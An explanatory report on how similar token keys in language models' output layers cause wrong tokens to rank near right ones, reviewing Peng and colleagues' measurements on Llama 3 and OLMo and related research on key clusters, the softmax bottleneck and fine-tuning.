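# Spurious correlations in the key vocabulary space of language models, and how fine-tuning can spread wrong knowledge to related tokens

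## How a language model scores the next token

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one piece, or token, at a time. At each step, it takes in the text so far, gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, picks one and appends it. To calculate these probabilities, the model first encodes the text so far as a vector (a list of numbers) called the query. It then compares the query with a stored vector for each token, called the token's key. The model uses the same keys for every text.

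Two tokens with nearly the same key therefore get nearly the same score in every context, even where one is right and the other is nonsense. Peng, An and Shang describe this problem in *Correlation and Navigation in the Vocabulary Key Representation Space of Language Models* (ICLR 2025). They claim that the few tokens a model ranks highest are mostly right, but that the ranks just below fill up with tokens whose keys resemble those of the top tokens, whether or not they fit the context. They also claim that fine-tuning on a correct token tends to raise the scores of tokens with similar keys rather than those of other correct tokens, so teaching a model something true might contribute to hallucinations, false statements that the model presents as fact.

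### Tokens

Current language models split text into subwords, usually with an algorithm called byte-pair encoding. A vocabulary of whole words would be enormous and would still lack any word coined later. Using single letters avoids both problems but makes every text very long. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) explains byte-pair encoding with the string abcababc. The most common adjacent pair is ab, so the algorithm adds a new symbol, d, to stand for it, and the string shrinks to dcddc. The most common pair is now dc, which the algorithm replaces with e, leaving ede.

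On large collections of real text, the same procedure gives common words their own tokens and leaves rarer ones in pieces. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of "highest", which splits into "high" and "est". A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers in other fields. The vocabulary also keeps the single letters the algorithm started from, which are important in this report.

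A true answer can begin with a token that the model ranks low. Peng and colleagues open their paper with the request "Show me some black and white animals". The model ranks "P" highest as the first token and continues it to "Panda". "Z" for "Zebra" and "C" for "Cow" come next. "Q" ranks fourth and leads to "Quokka", a small brown marsupial, and "X" ranks fifth and leads to "Xenopus", a genus of frogs. "Sk", the start of "Skunk", ranks 43rd.

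A first token counts as correct if the model, continuing from it, completes a true answer. The label therefore depends on the model as well as the token, and the letter "Q" is not false in itself. If a model continued "P" into "Parrot", "P" would be a wrong token for this request.

### From query to probability

Nearly the whole of a language model lies between the text and the query. A stack of layers, from a dozen to more than a hundred, works the text over until a single vector h remains at the current position. This is the query; many papers call it the final hidden state. The output layer then holds one key w_v for every token v, and the model computes each token's score as a dot product:

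z_v = w_v · h

That is, it multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The score z_v is the token's logit. Logits can take any value, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p_v = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

Godey and Artzi (2026) call the output layer the "LM head" in *Lost in Backpropagation*, while *The Latin Substrate* (2026) calls it the "unembedding matrix". The terms "query" and "key", which Peng and colleagues use, come from document search, where a system encodes a request as a query and ranks documents by the dot product of the query with their stored keys.

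The smallest Llama 3 model, which Peng and colleagues mainly probed, has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Its key matrix therefore contains about 524 million numbers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, Miyashita's *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) lists 201,088 tokens and vectors of 2,880 numbers. Some models save space by using the same matrix to turn input tokens into vectors and to score the next token. *Probability Signature* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-3B does this.

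Why similar keys tie two tokens together follows from the formula. Subtract one logit from another:

z_u − z_v = (w_u − w_v) · h

The scores of tokens u and v differ by at most the distance between their keys times the length of the query. The ratio of their probabilities, p_u / p_v, is e to the power of that difference in scores. So if two keys are close together in key space, the space where the keys lie, their tokens get similar scores from any query of a given length, in any context.

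Researchers often measure how close two keys are by the cosine of the angle between them. Miyashita takes this cosine as the degree to which the model treats tokens as "contextually interchangeable". That is a little too strong, because the cosine ignores length. If two keys point the same way but one is twice as long, the longer one gives twice the logit. The query's length matters less, because many models normalise the hidden state just before the output layer. This removes the effect of its original length, so its direction determines the ranking.

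### Three tokens in two dimensions

In a toy model of this effect, the request is again for black and white animals, but the vocabulary has only three tokens and each vector has two numbers instead of thousands. The query is h = (1, 0.6).

| First token | Answer | Key | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Panda (correct) | (2, 0) | 2.0 | 0.453 |
| Q | Quokka (wrong) | (1.6, 0.2) | 1.72 | 0.343 |
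| Sk | Skunk (correct) | (0, 2) | 1.2 | 0.204 |

The logit for "Q" is 1.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 1.72. The exponentials of the three logits are 7.39, 5.58 and 3.32, and dividing each by their total, 16.29, gives the probabilities in the last column.

The wrong token "Q" gets a higher logit than a correct one only because its key is close to that of "P". No number in the example encodes anything about quokkas. The query points mostly along the first coordinate, which raises the logit of "P", and 1.6 of the 1.72 in the logit of "Q" comes from that same coordinate. If the key of "Q" were moved to (0.4, 0.2) with the same query, its logit would drop to 0.52, the lowest of all the tokens. With the original keys, the distance between "P" and "Q" is about 0.45 and the length of the query is about 1.17, so their logits can differ by at most 0.52. For any query of that length, the probability of "Q" is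 therefore at least 59% of the probability of "P".

A better query, h = (1, 1), gives both correct tokens a logit of 2 and "Q" a logit of 1.8, but "Q" still gets 29% of the probability. The model can therefore rank the tokens correctly with these fixed keys, but the keys make a wrong ranking easy to produce and the wrong token's probability hard to remove.

Real models have thousands of directions in which a query can separate neighbours, far more than this. Godey and Artzi prove that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely next token its correct probability to any desired precision, whatever the size of the vocabulary. But their proof shows only that suitable keys and queries exist, and training may find worse ones. One therefore has to measure whether wrong neighbours crowd out right answers in an actual model.

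### Choosing a token, and learning from one

The model then uses these probabilities to choose a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so the toy model would always answer "Panda". Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the model would answer "Quokka" about a third of the time and "Skunk" a fifth of the time.

To adjust the draw, most systems divide all logits by a setting called temperature before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5 the toy probabilities become 0.56, 0.32 and 0.11; at 2 they become 0.39, 0.34 and 0.26. Raising the temperature is the usual way to get more varied answers. It makes "Skunk" more likely, but "Quokka" remains more likely than "Skunk" because temperature never changes the order. The problem affects users who want many answers or varied ones, while someone who wants only the single best answer may never run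 into it.

Training uses the same probabilities. For each position in a text, the model's cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The toy model's loss would be 0.79 if the text continued with "P" and 1.59 if it continued with "Sk". An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's numbers slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over a vast body of text (about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3, as Baptista and colleagues report). At each position, only the token that came next counts as correct. Where a text says "Panda", "Sk" is therefore just as wrong as "Q", even though skunks, like pandas, are black and white and quokkas are not.

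Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts, often with the same loss. Developers use it to add knowledge or to change how a model behaves. Meta, for instance, made llama-3-8b-instruct by fine-tuning llama-3-8b on example answers and then training it further on human preferences.

### Attention keys and memory keys

The word "key" has two other uses in the same models that are easy to confuse with this one. Both refer to parts of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design. Its attention layers move information between positions in the text. Each layer computes a query, a key and a value from the current vector at each position. The match between one position's query and another's key determines how much of the other's value the layer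 mixes in. These attention keys depend on the text, so "bank" gets a different key after "river" than after "savings". They also differ from layer to layer, whereas the vocabulary key for "bank" stays fixed while the model is in use.

In one influential interpretation, the transformer's feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, also have keys. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, found that each row of such a layer's first matrix, a memory key, responds to recognisable patterns in the input. One key responded to text ending in a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7". The matching row of the second matrix, called the value, then shifts the prediction toward certain next tokens. Memory keys are fixed after training, as vocabulary keys are, but they match patterns in the input, and their number doesn't depend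 on the size of the vocabulary. The model they studied had 65,536 memory keys, 4,096 in each of 16 layers.

The attention and feed-forward layers compute the query. The model then scores the query against the vocabulary keys, and no later step in the model revises those scores.

### Why "spurious"

Peng and colleagues call the link between "P" and "Q" a spurious correlation. Bell and Wang (2024) explain in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that the term's older, statistical meaning is a correlation without causation, arising by chance or from some third factor. In machine learning it usually means a misleading pattern in the training data. Their stock example is a program that learns to tell cows from camels. Photographs mostly show cows on grass and camels on sand, so the program learns the background and mistakes a cow on sand for a camel.

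Language models also pick up such patterns. For *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people with attributes such as a birth city and an employer, trained models on texts describing half of them and kept the other half for testing. They controlled how reliably a person's surname predicted an attribute. As they strengthened the link, the models gave more confident false answers that followed the surname, and the usual methods for detecting hallucinations worked less well.

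Two tokens' probabilities move together because their keys are similar, whether or not both tokens suit the context. "Q" can rise along with "P" even if no training text connects pandas with quokkas, and removing every false statement about quokkas from the data would not prevent this. The correlation is spurious because the context gives no reason for the two tokens to go together. This differs from the statistician's sense of a spurious correlation, in which causation is missing, since similar keys do cause similar scores.

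This looser usage is common. Bell and Wang found that machine-learning researchers rarely apply the causal definition and tend to judge a correlation by its effects, for instance by whether it is relevant to the task. By that standard, the similarity between two keys can be useful in one context and spurious in another. Treating capital letters as nearly equivalent helps a model after "Choose one of the following answers:", but not when a capital letter is the first piece of an animal's name. Peng and colleagues call this similarity spurious in "many contexts" rather than in all of them.

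Training data affects the scores indirectly, because the model learned its keys from that data. Tokens that appear in similar contexts tend to get similar vectors, a principle that Barolo describes for the vectors a model uses to read its input. Single capital letters appear in similar contexts, as initials, grades and list labels. The model has only one key per letter, so it has to use that same key when the topic is pandas.

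## Which tokens have similar keys, and whether training changes them

### Clusters in Llama 3

Capital letters are one of many groups of tokens with similar keys. To find these groups in Llama 3, Peng and colleagues sorted the model's keys into 1,024 clusters with the K-means algorithm. It starts from 1,024 centre points, assigns each key to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its keys, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. With 128,000 tokens, the average cluster holds 125. Some clusters may be much larger than others, because K-means doesn't guarantee equal sizes, although Peng and colleagues chose it in the belief that it produces them.

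| Some tokens in the cluster | Apparent link |
|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | Single capital letters |
| 0, 1, 2, 00, 20, 201 | Numbers |
| wonder, beautiful, amazing, excellent | Praise |
| echo, printf, urn | Programming commands that print text, plus "urn" |
| elf, eld, elp, els, elves | The letters "el" |
| lob, lunch, lens, lip, lobby, laptop | A first letter "l" |

Peng and colleagues see no valid reason for some of the clusters, especially those made of word fragments, such as "elf, eld, elp". These tokens do share some letters, as do "lunch" and "laptop". But few questions are about spelling, so a model that makes "laptop" more likely whenever it makes "lunch" more likely will usually be making a mistake.

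Other models have similar groups, though not always the same ones. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) lists some nearest neighbours from GPT2-medium, a small, older OpenAI model. "Nissan" is close to "Mazda", "Hyundai" and "Toyota", and "2018" is close to other years. The neighbours listed for "Z" include "ze", "zig" and "zipper", but no other capital letters. Peng and colleagues write that "P" and "Q" are generally similar across models, but the capital-letter cluster may be looser in some models than in Llama 3.

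Lee and colleagues also took a token's 1,200 nearest neighbours and counted how many directions it takes to account for 95% of the variation among them. The count was 508 for the number "56", 616 for "Z", and 635 for the fragment "oit", whose neighbours include "mathemat" and "yip". For a random point, it was about 605. Tokens with low counts tended to have neighbours that are related in meaning. Fragments and single letters, which often open an answer, can therefore have some of the least meaningful neighbourhoods.

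Miyashita looked for groups with a different method, singular value decomposition, which breaks the key matrix into perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly each can affect the scores. For each direction, Miyashita listed the 20 tokens whose scores it raises most and averaged the cosines between their keys. In GPT-OSS-120B, the strongest direction raises the scores of punctuation and words like "and" and "the". In Google's Gemma-2-2B, it raises those of words spelled as in old printed books, which used a long "s" that looks like an "f". The average cosine among these is 0.88, so the model gives them similar scores almost regardless of what they mean. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B, several directions raise the scores of Korean characters that share a script but little meaning, with average cosines around 0.65.

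### How training arranges the keys

Models start with random keys, and training moves them. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, give the formula for this movement. Leaving aside a small term that shrinks all the keys, one step of plain gradient descent changes the key of token v by

Δw_v = η (y_v − p_v) h

Here η is a small step size, h is the query, p_v is the probability the model gave v, and y_v is 1 if v came next in the text and 0 otherwise. The key of the token that came next therefore moves toward the query, and every other token's key moves away from the query in proportion to that token's probability.

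"Nissan" and "Toyota" both follow phrases such as "she drove an old". These phrases produce similar queries, so training pulls both keys in similar directions. When "Toyota" comes next, training also pushes the key of "Nissan" away, but over many texts the pulls and pushes balance once each token's probability matches how often it occurs. If two tokens were equally likely in every context, the loss would be lowest when their scores were always equal, and the simplest way to achieve that is to give them the same key.

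Training can give related tokens similar keys even without any information about what the tokens mean. *Probability Signature* describes a small network trained on addition problems, in which the keys of the answer tokens ended up in numerical order.

Keys also reflect how common a token is. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) reports that the logarithm of a token's average probability rises almost linearly with its key's position along one direction shared by all keys. Moving a token's key along that direction raised or lowered the token's average probability. Two tokens can therefore have somewhat similar keys just because both are common or both are rare.

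### Unused and rare tokens

Google left 99 tokens in Gemma 3's vocabulary unused so that developers could assign their own meanings to them. Lazić and colleagues found that the keys of these tokens grow more similar during training, even though the tokens never occur in the training text.

They prove a version of this for plain gradient descent with weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all of a model's numbers slightly at each step. If neither of two tokens ever occurs in the training data, then after one step the distance between their keys is at most

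(1 − ηλ + ηr²p) × the old distance

where λ is the strength of the weight decay, r is the greatest length a query can have, and p is the highest probability that the model gives to either token. Once the model has learned almost never to predict the two tokens, p is close to zero and the distance shrinks at every step. If each step removed 0.01% of it, half would be gone after about 6,900 steps.

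Shrinking alone would not change the angle between the two keys. But every query also pushes both keys away from itself by almost the same amount, because their probabilities are almost equal. These pushes keep renewing the component the keys share, while the difference between them shrinks.

The table gives the average cosine between pairs of keys in Gemma 3. Google trained the instruct versions further to follow instructions.

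| Model size (parameters) | Unused tokens, pretrained | Unused tokens, instruct | Random used tokens, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| 4 billion | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 12 billion | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| 27 billion | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.01 |

Lazić and colleagues call this a collapse, which is a fair description of the smallest model. In the larger ones, the unused tokens are clearly more alike than ordinary tokens, but at a cosine of 0.24 they are still easy to tell apart.

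The effect may slow fine-tuning. Lazić and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest model on logic puzzles whose symbols were unused tokens, English adjectives or letters. The model reached about 90% accuracy in under 500 steps with adjectives or letters, but took about 5,000 with unused tokens. Similar keys could explain the delay, but so could the fact that the model had never been trained on those tokens.

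There is less evidence for tokens that are merely rare. In the smallest Gemma 3 model, many of the token pairs that became more similar during instruction training were pieces of web-page code or characters from non-Latin scripts. The cosine similarity of one pair of code fragments rose from −0.04 to 0.27. Lazić and colleagues suspect that these tokens seldom appear in the instruction data, but they cannot check this, and they doubt that the change does much harm.

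### More tokens than dimensions

Clusters of similar keys exist because training put those tokens together, not because the key space has too few dimensions to keep them apart. Llama 3 8B has about 31 tokens for every dimension of its key space, and the smallest Gemma 3 has about 228. But with 128,000 random keys in 4,096 dimensions, as in Llama 3 8B, almost all pairs would have a cosine within 0.05 of zero, and the closest pair would reach only about 0.1.

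Having fewer dimensions than tokens makes the tokens' scores depend on one another. A table of logits with a row for each context and a column for each token has rank at most D, the number of dimensions, no matter how many contexts it includes. This means that some set of at most D columns determines all the others. Yang and colleagues described this limit, now known as the softmax bottleneck, in 2018.

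The toy model for black and white animals has three tokens but only two dimensions, so the logits of two tokens determine the logit of the third. The key of "Q" is 0.8 times the key of "P" plus 0.1 times the key of "Sk", so for any query, the logit of "Q" is 0.8 times the logit of "P" plus 0.1 times the logit of "Sk".

A token can't rank first if its key is a weighted average of other tokens' keys, because its score is then the same weighted average of their scores and can't exceed the largest of them. Demeter and colleagues (2020) showed that this limits the probability of some less frequent words. Grivas and colleagues (2022) searched 7 language models and 143 translation models for tokens that can't rank first, and found them in 13 of the translation models and none of the language models. All were infrequent, noisy tokens, so most users need not worry about them.

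A different consequence matters more for questions with several right answers. Chang and McCallum (2022), in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, argue that a model may be unable to favour two separate answers at once. Suppose that in the toy model "X", for the frog Xenopus, has the key (1, 1). This lies exactly halfway between the key of "P", (2, 0), and the key of "Sk", (0, 2). The logit of "X" is then always the average of the other two:

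| Query | P (correct) | X (wrong) | Sk (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.6) | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| (1, 1) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| (0.6, 1) | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The wrong answer either scores higher than one of the correct answers or ties with both, so no query can rank "Panda" and "Skunk" first and second, however well the rest of the model processes the request.

A third dimension would remove the problem. If the key of "X" were (1, 1, 0.5) and the other two keys had a third coordinate of 0, a query with a third coordinate of −2 would lower the logit of "X" by 1 without changing the other two logits. Real keys have thousands of coordinates, so a key that lies exactly between two others should be rare.

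*The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) proves that even with random keys, some query gives the right probabilities to a fairly large number of top-ranked tokens. Its experiments on random and trained keys support this. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) reports a compatible result, based on counts of which tokens follow various contexts in real text. The best approximation found for these counts, using no more dimensions than the model has, was closer to them than the model's own predictions, so the bottleneck didn't account for all of the model's error. The paper leaves open whether this would hold for a larger sample.

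The two results weaken the argument that a lack of dimensions forces wrong answers into the ranking. As with the two-dimensional proof by Godey and Artzi, though, a suitable query may exist without the model ever learning to produce it. (They also found that the output layer discards part of the training signal, which can make good queries harder to learn.)

### Llama 3 before and after fine-tuning

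If fine-tuning rearranged the keys, it could pull apart tokens that pretraining had wrongly put together. To see whether this happens, Peng and colleagues compared the keys of llama-3-8b with those of llama-3-8b-instruct in three ways:

- For every token, they calculated the cosine between its key before and after the further training. Nearly all the values were above 0.99.
- For 100,000 random pairs of tokens, they calculated how much the cosine between the two keys had changed. The changes were close to zero.
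- For 10,000 random tokens, they ranked the whole vocabulary by similarity to that token, before and after. The correlation between the two rankings was nearly always above 0.99.

The instruct model behaves very differently from the base model, but its keys are almost the same. Peng and colleagues infer that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to produce different queries. If so, a model learns "Panda" by moving its query toward the key of "P", which also brings the query closer to the key of "Q".

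This inference is reasonable, but the three measurements are weaker evidence than they look. A cosine of 0.998 between the old and new key means that the key has moved by about 6% of its length. In the probing experiments by Peng and colleagues, the average cosine between a query and its top-ranked keys stayed below 0.2. At such low cosines, a move of this size exactly in the direction of the query could change the token's score by a third, which is easily enough to reorder the ranking. A move in a random direction would change the score by only about half a percent. But under the update formula above, keys move along the queries that occur in training, so one can't assume that their movements are random.

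The second and third measurements are also weak evidence about close neighbours. If the 1,024 clusters were equal in size, only about a hundred of the 100,000 random pairs would come from the same cluster, so the measurements could miss a modest change inside clusters. Comparing only pairs like "P" and "Q" would be more informative.

Peng and colleagues also conclude that the keys settle very early. But their comparison starts with a model that has finished pretraining, so it shows only that the keys had settled by then.

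### Other models

Some other pairs of models show the same thing. Lee and colleagues calculated the cosines among 20,000 random tokens in Llama 3 models of several sizes. The cosines from each base model and its instruct version had a correlation close to 1. Miyashita found that the 30 strongest directions in Gemma-2-2B raised the same tokens before and after instruction training, and that the average cosine among those tokens changed by less than 0.003.

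In Qwen2.5-1.5B, by contrast, several directions in the base model mainly raised brackets and punctuation, while the corresponding directions in the instruct model raised words from Turkish, Korean and English. Miyashita concludes that the further training changed the output layer directly. That may be right, but the method can exaggerate such changes. Each direction has two ends, and the choice of which end to call the top is arbitrary, so an unchanged direction can appear with a completely different list of tokens. Several of Qwen's directions are also nearly equal in strength, so a small change to the keys can mix them. Comparing each token's key before and after the further training, as Peng and colleagues did for Llama 3, would show how much the keys changed.

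None of these comparisons separates the effects of fine-tuning from those of the reinforcement learning that usually follows it, in which a model learns from scores given to its own outputs. Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), whom Miyashita cites, found that reinforcement learning changes only 5% to 30% of a model's parameters. That figure covers the whole model, and the percentage for the output layer could be higher or lower.

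### Models that share input and output vectors

In models that use the same matrix to read tokens and to score them, a key can also change when its token appears anywhere in a training text. The training step may adjust the vector for "Q" so that the model reads "Q" better, which also changes how the model scores it. In a model with separate matrices, reading a token doesn't directly affect its key.

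Some model families share the matrix only at certain sizes. According to Lee and colleagues, Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters share it, while those with 8, 11 and 70 billion don't, so the Llama 3 8B comparison concerns a model with separate matrices. GPT-2 and Gemma 2 models share it at every size they studied, and Lazić and colleagues report the same for Gemma 3. Sharing doesn't necessarily make keys less stable, since Gemma-2-2B shares its matrix and its strongest directions hardly changed.

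### Swapping and freezing the output layer

A more direct test is to fine-tune a model on new facts and then put the old keys back. If the model still recalls the facts, it must have stored them mainly in the layers that compute the query. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) did this as a check within a larger study, *Dynamic Weight Grafting*. They fine-tuned small models, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma, on roughly 10,000 short texts about 1,000 invented films. They then asked each model to complete sentences such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with", and counted an answer as correct if the right name was among the five most probable tokens.

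Nief and colleagues built hybrids that used the fine-tuned layers at some positions in the sentence and the original layers at others. They scored each hybrid with both the original and the fine-tuned keys. The overall pattern was the same, which supports the view that the new facts were mostly in the queries. But when only the first actor's name went through fine-tuned layers, accuracy was higher with the fine-tuned keys. The test counted only the right names, so it didn't measure whether the small changes to the keys raised or lowered the scores of similar wrong names.

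A model's other layers can learn to produce suitable queries even when the keys are frozen at random values and carry no information about the tokens. Lazić and colleagues trained small models on logic puzzles while holding all token vectors at their random starting values. The models still learned the puzzles, and they could also handle symbols that had never appeared in training, where models with trainable vectors failed. Random keys have no clusters, so they would also avoid the problem of "P" and "Q". But Lazić and colleagues note that general-purpose models usually do better with trainable vectors. When "Nissan" and "Toyota" have similar keys, what a model learns about the contexts of one can help it predict the other, and a model with frozen random keys loses that advantage.

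## Measuring wrong neighbours among predicted answers

Peng and colleagues tested whether wrong neighbours crowd out right answers in a real model. They asked llama-3-8b-instruct for examples of various things, then checked which answer each of its 100 most likely first tokens led to.

### How the test works

The test uses 60 requests, such as "Please show me some scientists". They cover 12 categories: sports leagues, astronomical objects, scientists, landmarks, countries, cities, TV channels, restaurants, companies, creatures, diseases and foods. Each category also has four subcategories, which for scientists are computer scientists, social scientists, female scientists and German scientists. Every request has several right answers, so several first tokens can be correct.

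Each request goes through the same steps:

1. The model reads the request and the start of a numbered list, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.
2. Peng and colleagues take the 100 likeliest tokens. Starting from each one in turn, the model completes an answer by greedy decoding.
3. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judges whether the answer is a correct reply to the request. If it replies "Yes", the first token counts as correct.
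4. Peng and colleagues set aside the ten top-ranked tokens and split the other 90 into two groups, using the 1,024 clusters of keys.

To define the groups, write v_i for the token ranked i and C(v) for the cluster that contains token v. A token ranked 11 to 100 is in-top-cluster if it shares a cluster with at least one of the ten top-ranked tokens, and out-of-top-cluster if it doesn't:

In-top-cluster = { v_i : 10 < i ≤ 100 and C(v_i) = C(v_j) for some j ≤ 10 }

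Out-of-top-cluster = { v_i : 10 < i ≤ 100 and C(v_i) ≠ C(v_j) for every j ≤ 10 }

In the request for black and white animals, "P" ranks first and belongs to the cluster of capital letters, so any capital letter ranked 11 to 100 is in-top-cluster. "Sk", ranked 43rd, is out-of-top-cluster unless its cluster includes another top-ten token.

The measure covers only the middle ranks. "Q" and "X" rank fourth and fifth, so it leaves out "Quokka" and "Xenopus", the two wrong answers that made this example striking. It also doesn't require the neighbour in the top ten to be correct, so a token can be in-top-cluster because it resembles a wrong answer.

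The results depend on GPT-4o's verdicts. GPT-4o was right 92.71% of the time on a labelled set of examples from earlier research, though these were fairly easy cases, such as whether "United Kingdom" and "London" are countries. Peng and colleagues also checked 600 of its verdicts on Llama's answers by hand and agreed with all but 32 of them (94.67% agreement).

If the judge made mistakes equally often in both groups, those mistakes would make the difference between the groups look smaller than it is. But Peng and colleagues don't report the error rate for each group, and some subcategories, such as "expensive restaurant" and "small country", have no clear boundary.

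### Results for Llama 3 8B

Peng and colleagues first mapped the keys for three requests using t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two. The maps showed wrong tokens close to the top-ranked ones. Because t-SNE distorts distances, the counts are better evidence. Each figure in the table is an average over a category's five requests.

| Category | Accuracy, in-top-cluster | Accuracy, out-of-top-cluster | Average rank, in-top-cluster | Average rank, out-of-top-cluster |
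|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomical objects | 49.21% | 71.80% | 54.4 | 56.7 |
| Scientists | 50.62% | 64.17% | 52.7 | 58.5 |
| Sports leagues | 50.12% | 60.36% | 54.0 | 57.0 |
| Countries | 61.66% | 68.61% | 54.7 | 55.7 |
| Landmarks | 70.64% | 76.65% | 54.8 | 56.1 |
| Diseases | 65.55% | 71.44% | 50.5 | 59.6 |
| Foods | 68.00% | 73.66% | 50.1 | 59.9 |
| Restaurants | 71.15% | 75.97% | 52.0 | 59.4 |
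| Creatures | 72.87% | 77.66% | 50.5 | 61.7 |
| Companies | 76.41% | 81.00% | 52.0 | 59.8 |
| Cities | 65.50% | 69.87% | 52.0 | 59.3 |
| TV channels | 60.33% | 62.97% | 54.6 | 57.0 |

In all 12 categories, the out-of-top-cluster tokens are more accurate than the in-top-cluster tokens, yet the model ranks them lower on average. Averaged over the categories, the accuracies are 71.2% and 63.5% respectively. If the ranking reflected only how well each token suits the request, the model would rank the out-of-top-cluster tokens higher.

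Some of the individual results could easily be due to chance, because each category has only 450 middle-ranked tokens, about half of them in each group. With so few tokens, a gap of four or five points would often arise by chance, so the 2.6-point gap for TV channels is weak evidence on its own. The 22.6-point gap for astronomical objects is far too large to explain this way. The agreement between categories is also unlikely to be chance. Twelve coin tosses all come up heads about once in 4,000 tries, though the true odds are less extreme because the same tokens can appear in several categories.

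The effect is modest, though. For each request, about 16 of the roughly 45 tokens that share a cluster with a top-ranked token are wrong, as are about 13 of the roughly 45 that don't. That is a difference of three or four wrong tokens out of 90. The ranking also remains informative overall, since about 76% of the 50 top-ranked tokens are correct, compared with about 67% of those ranked 11 to 100.

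The size of the in-top-cluster group shows how strongly the keys shape the middle ranks. The ten top-ranked tokens belong to at most ten of the 1,024 clusters. If all clusters were the same size, those clusters would hold at most about 1% of the vocabulary, yet half of the next 90 tokens come from them. The group's size doesn't mean the similarity is spurious. If "Mars" is in the top ten for a request for planets, "Venus" should come soon after it. Nearly two thirds of the in-top-cluster tokens are correct.

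### Repeating the comparison

Peng and colleagues repeated the test with sampled answers, a second set of clusters and two other models. The accuracies below are averages over the 12 categories.

| Test | Accuracy, in-top-cluster | Accuracy, out-of-top-cluster | Categories where out-of-top-cluster tokens are more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original test | 63.5% | 71.2% | 12 of 12 |
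| Llama 3 8B, sampled answers | 51.6% | 65.1% | 12 of 12 |
| Llama 3 8B, second clustering | 64.6% | 73.2% | 11 of 12 |
| Llama 3 70B | 47.2% | 66.8% | 12 of 12 |
| OLMo 7B | 49.0% | 54.3% | 10 of 12 |

Greedy decoding shows only one of the answers that can begin with a given token, so in the second test the model completed each first token five times by sampling. Accuracy fell by 12 points for in-top-cluster tokens, but by only 6 for the others. This may be because in-top-cluster tokens are more often short fragments such as "S", which leave more of the answer to be chosen at random than a full word like "Saturn" does.

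K-means can produce different clusters when it starts from different centre points, so the third test uses a second set of clusters. With this set, the in-top-cluster tokens for sports leagues were slightly more accurate than the others (57.08% against 55.78%), whereas with the original clusters they had been 10 points less accurate. For landmarks, the order of the average ranks reversed, and the average for in-top-cluster tokens is now slightly lower. The overall pattern remained, but the result for a single category depends on which set of clusters is used. The paper may also contain a copying error, because the group sizes printed for the first six categories in this test are identical to those printed for OLMo.

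The larger model, llama-3-70b-instruct, has the widest gap: for foods, 81.08% of out-of-top-cluster tokens are correct, compared with 48.33% of in-top-cluster tokens. About 59 of the 90 middle-ranked tokens are in-top-cluster, and about 31 of these are wrong. If they were as accurate as the other group, only about 11 would be wrong. A larger model therefore doesn't necessarily have less of this problem. The one exception is in the rankings for TV channels, where the model places in-top-cluster tokens lower on average, not higher.

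OLMo, an open model with a different vocabulary, gives weaker support. Its in-top-cluster tokens are more accurate than the others for cities (64.12% against 61.14%) and restaurants (63.31% against 58.15%). For landmarks, countries and companies, the two groups differ by about a point or less. For sports leagues, the in-top-cluster tokens are less accurate, but they also rank lower on average, so as a group they aren't ranked too high. Peng and colleagues describe the OLMo results as consistent with the main ones. This holds on average, but only about half of the categories show a clear gap in accuracy.

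Peng and colleagues also ran a check without GPT-4o as the judge, asking for words starting with a given letter and looking at the first letter of each answer. Tokens outside the top cluster were more accurate for every letter except W and X, which rules out judging errors as the cause, at least for this task.

The task is especially hard for a model whose capital letters have similar keys. If the request is for words starting with "P" and "P" is in the top ten, every other capital letter ranked 11 to 100 is both in-top-cluster and wrong. The result shows that neighbours of a right token can reach the middle ranks when they are certain to be wrong, but few ordinary requests depend on spelling.

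### Other possible explanations

These tests all compare tokens without changing a key to see whether the ranking improves, so another difference between the two groups could explain the gap.

If similar keys lift wrong tokens, we would expect this pattern. A token can reach the top 100 because it suits the request or because its key resembles that of a top-ranked token. A token without such a neighbour is therefore more likely to suit the request. But anything else that raised many in-top-cluster tokens regardless of the request would produce the same pattern.

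One alternative explanation is the type of token. When a capital letter is in the top ten, the in-top-cluster group can include up to 25 other capital letters. After a single letter, the model still has to produce nearly the whole answer, and few categories have a well-known member for every letter of the alphabet. Letters might therefore lead to wrong answers more often than whole words do, even if the letters' keys had nothing in common.

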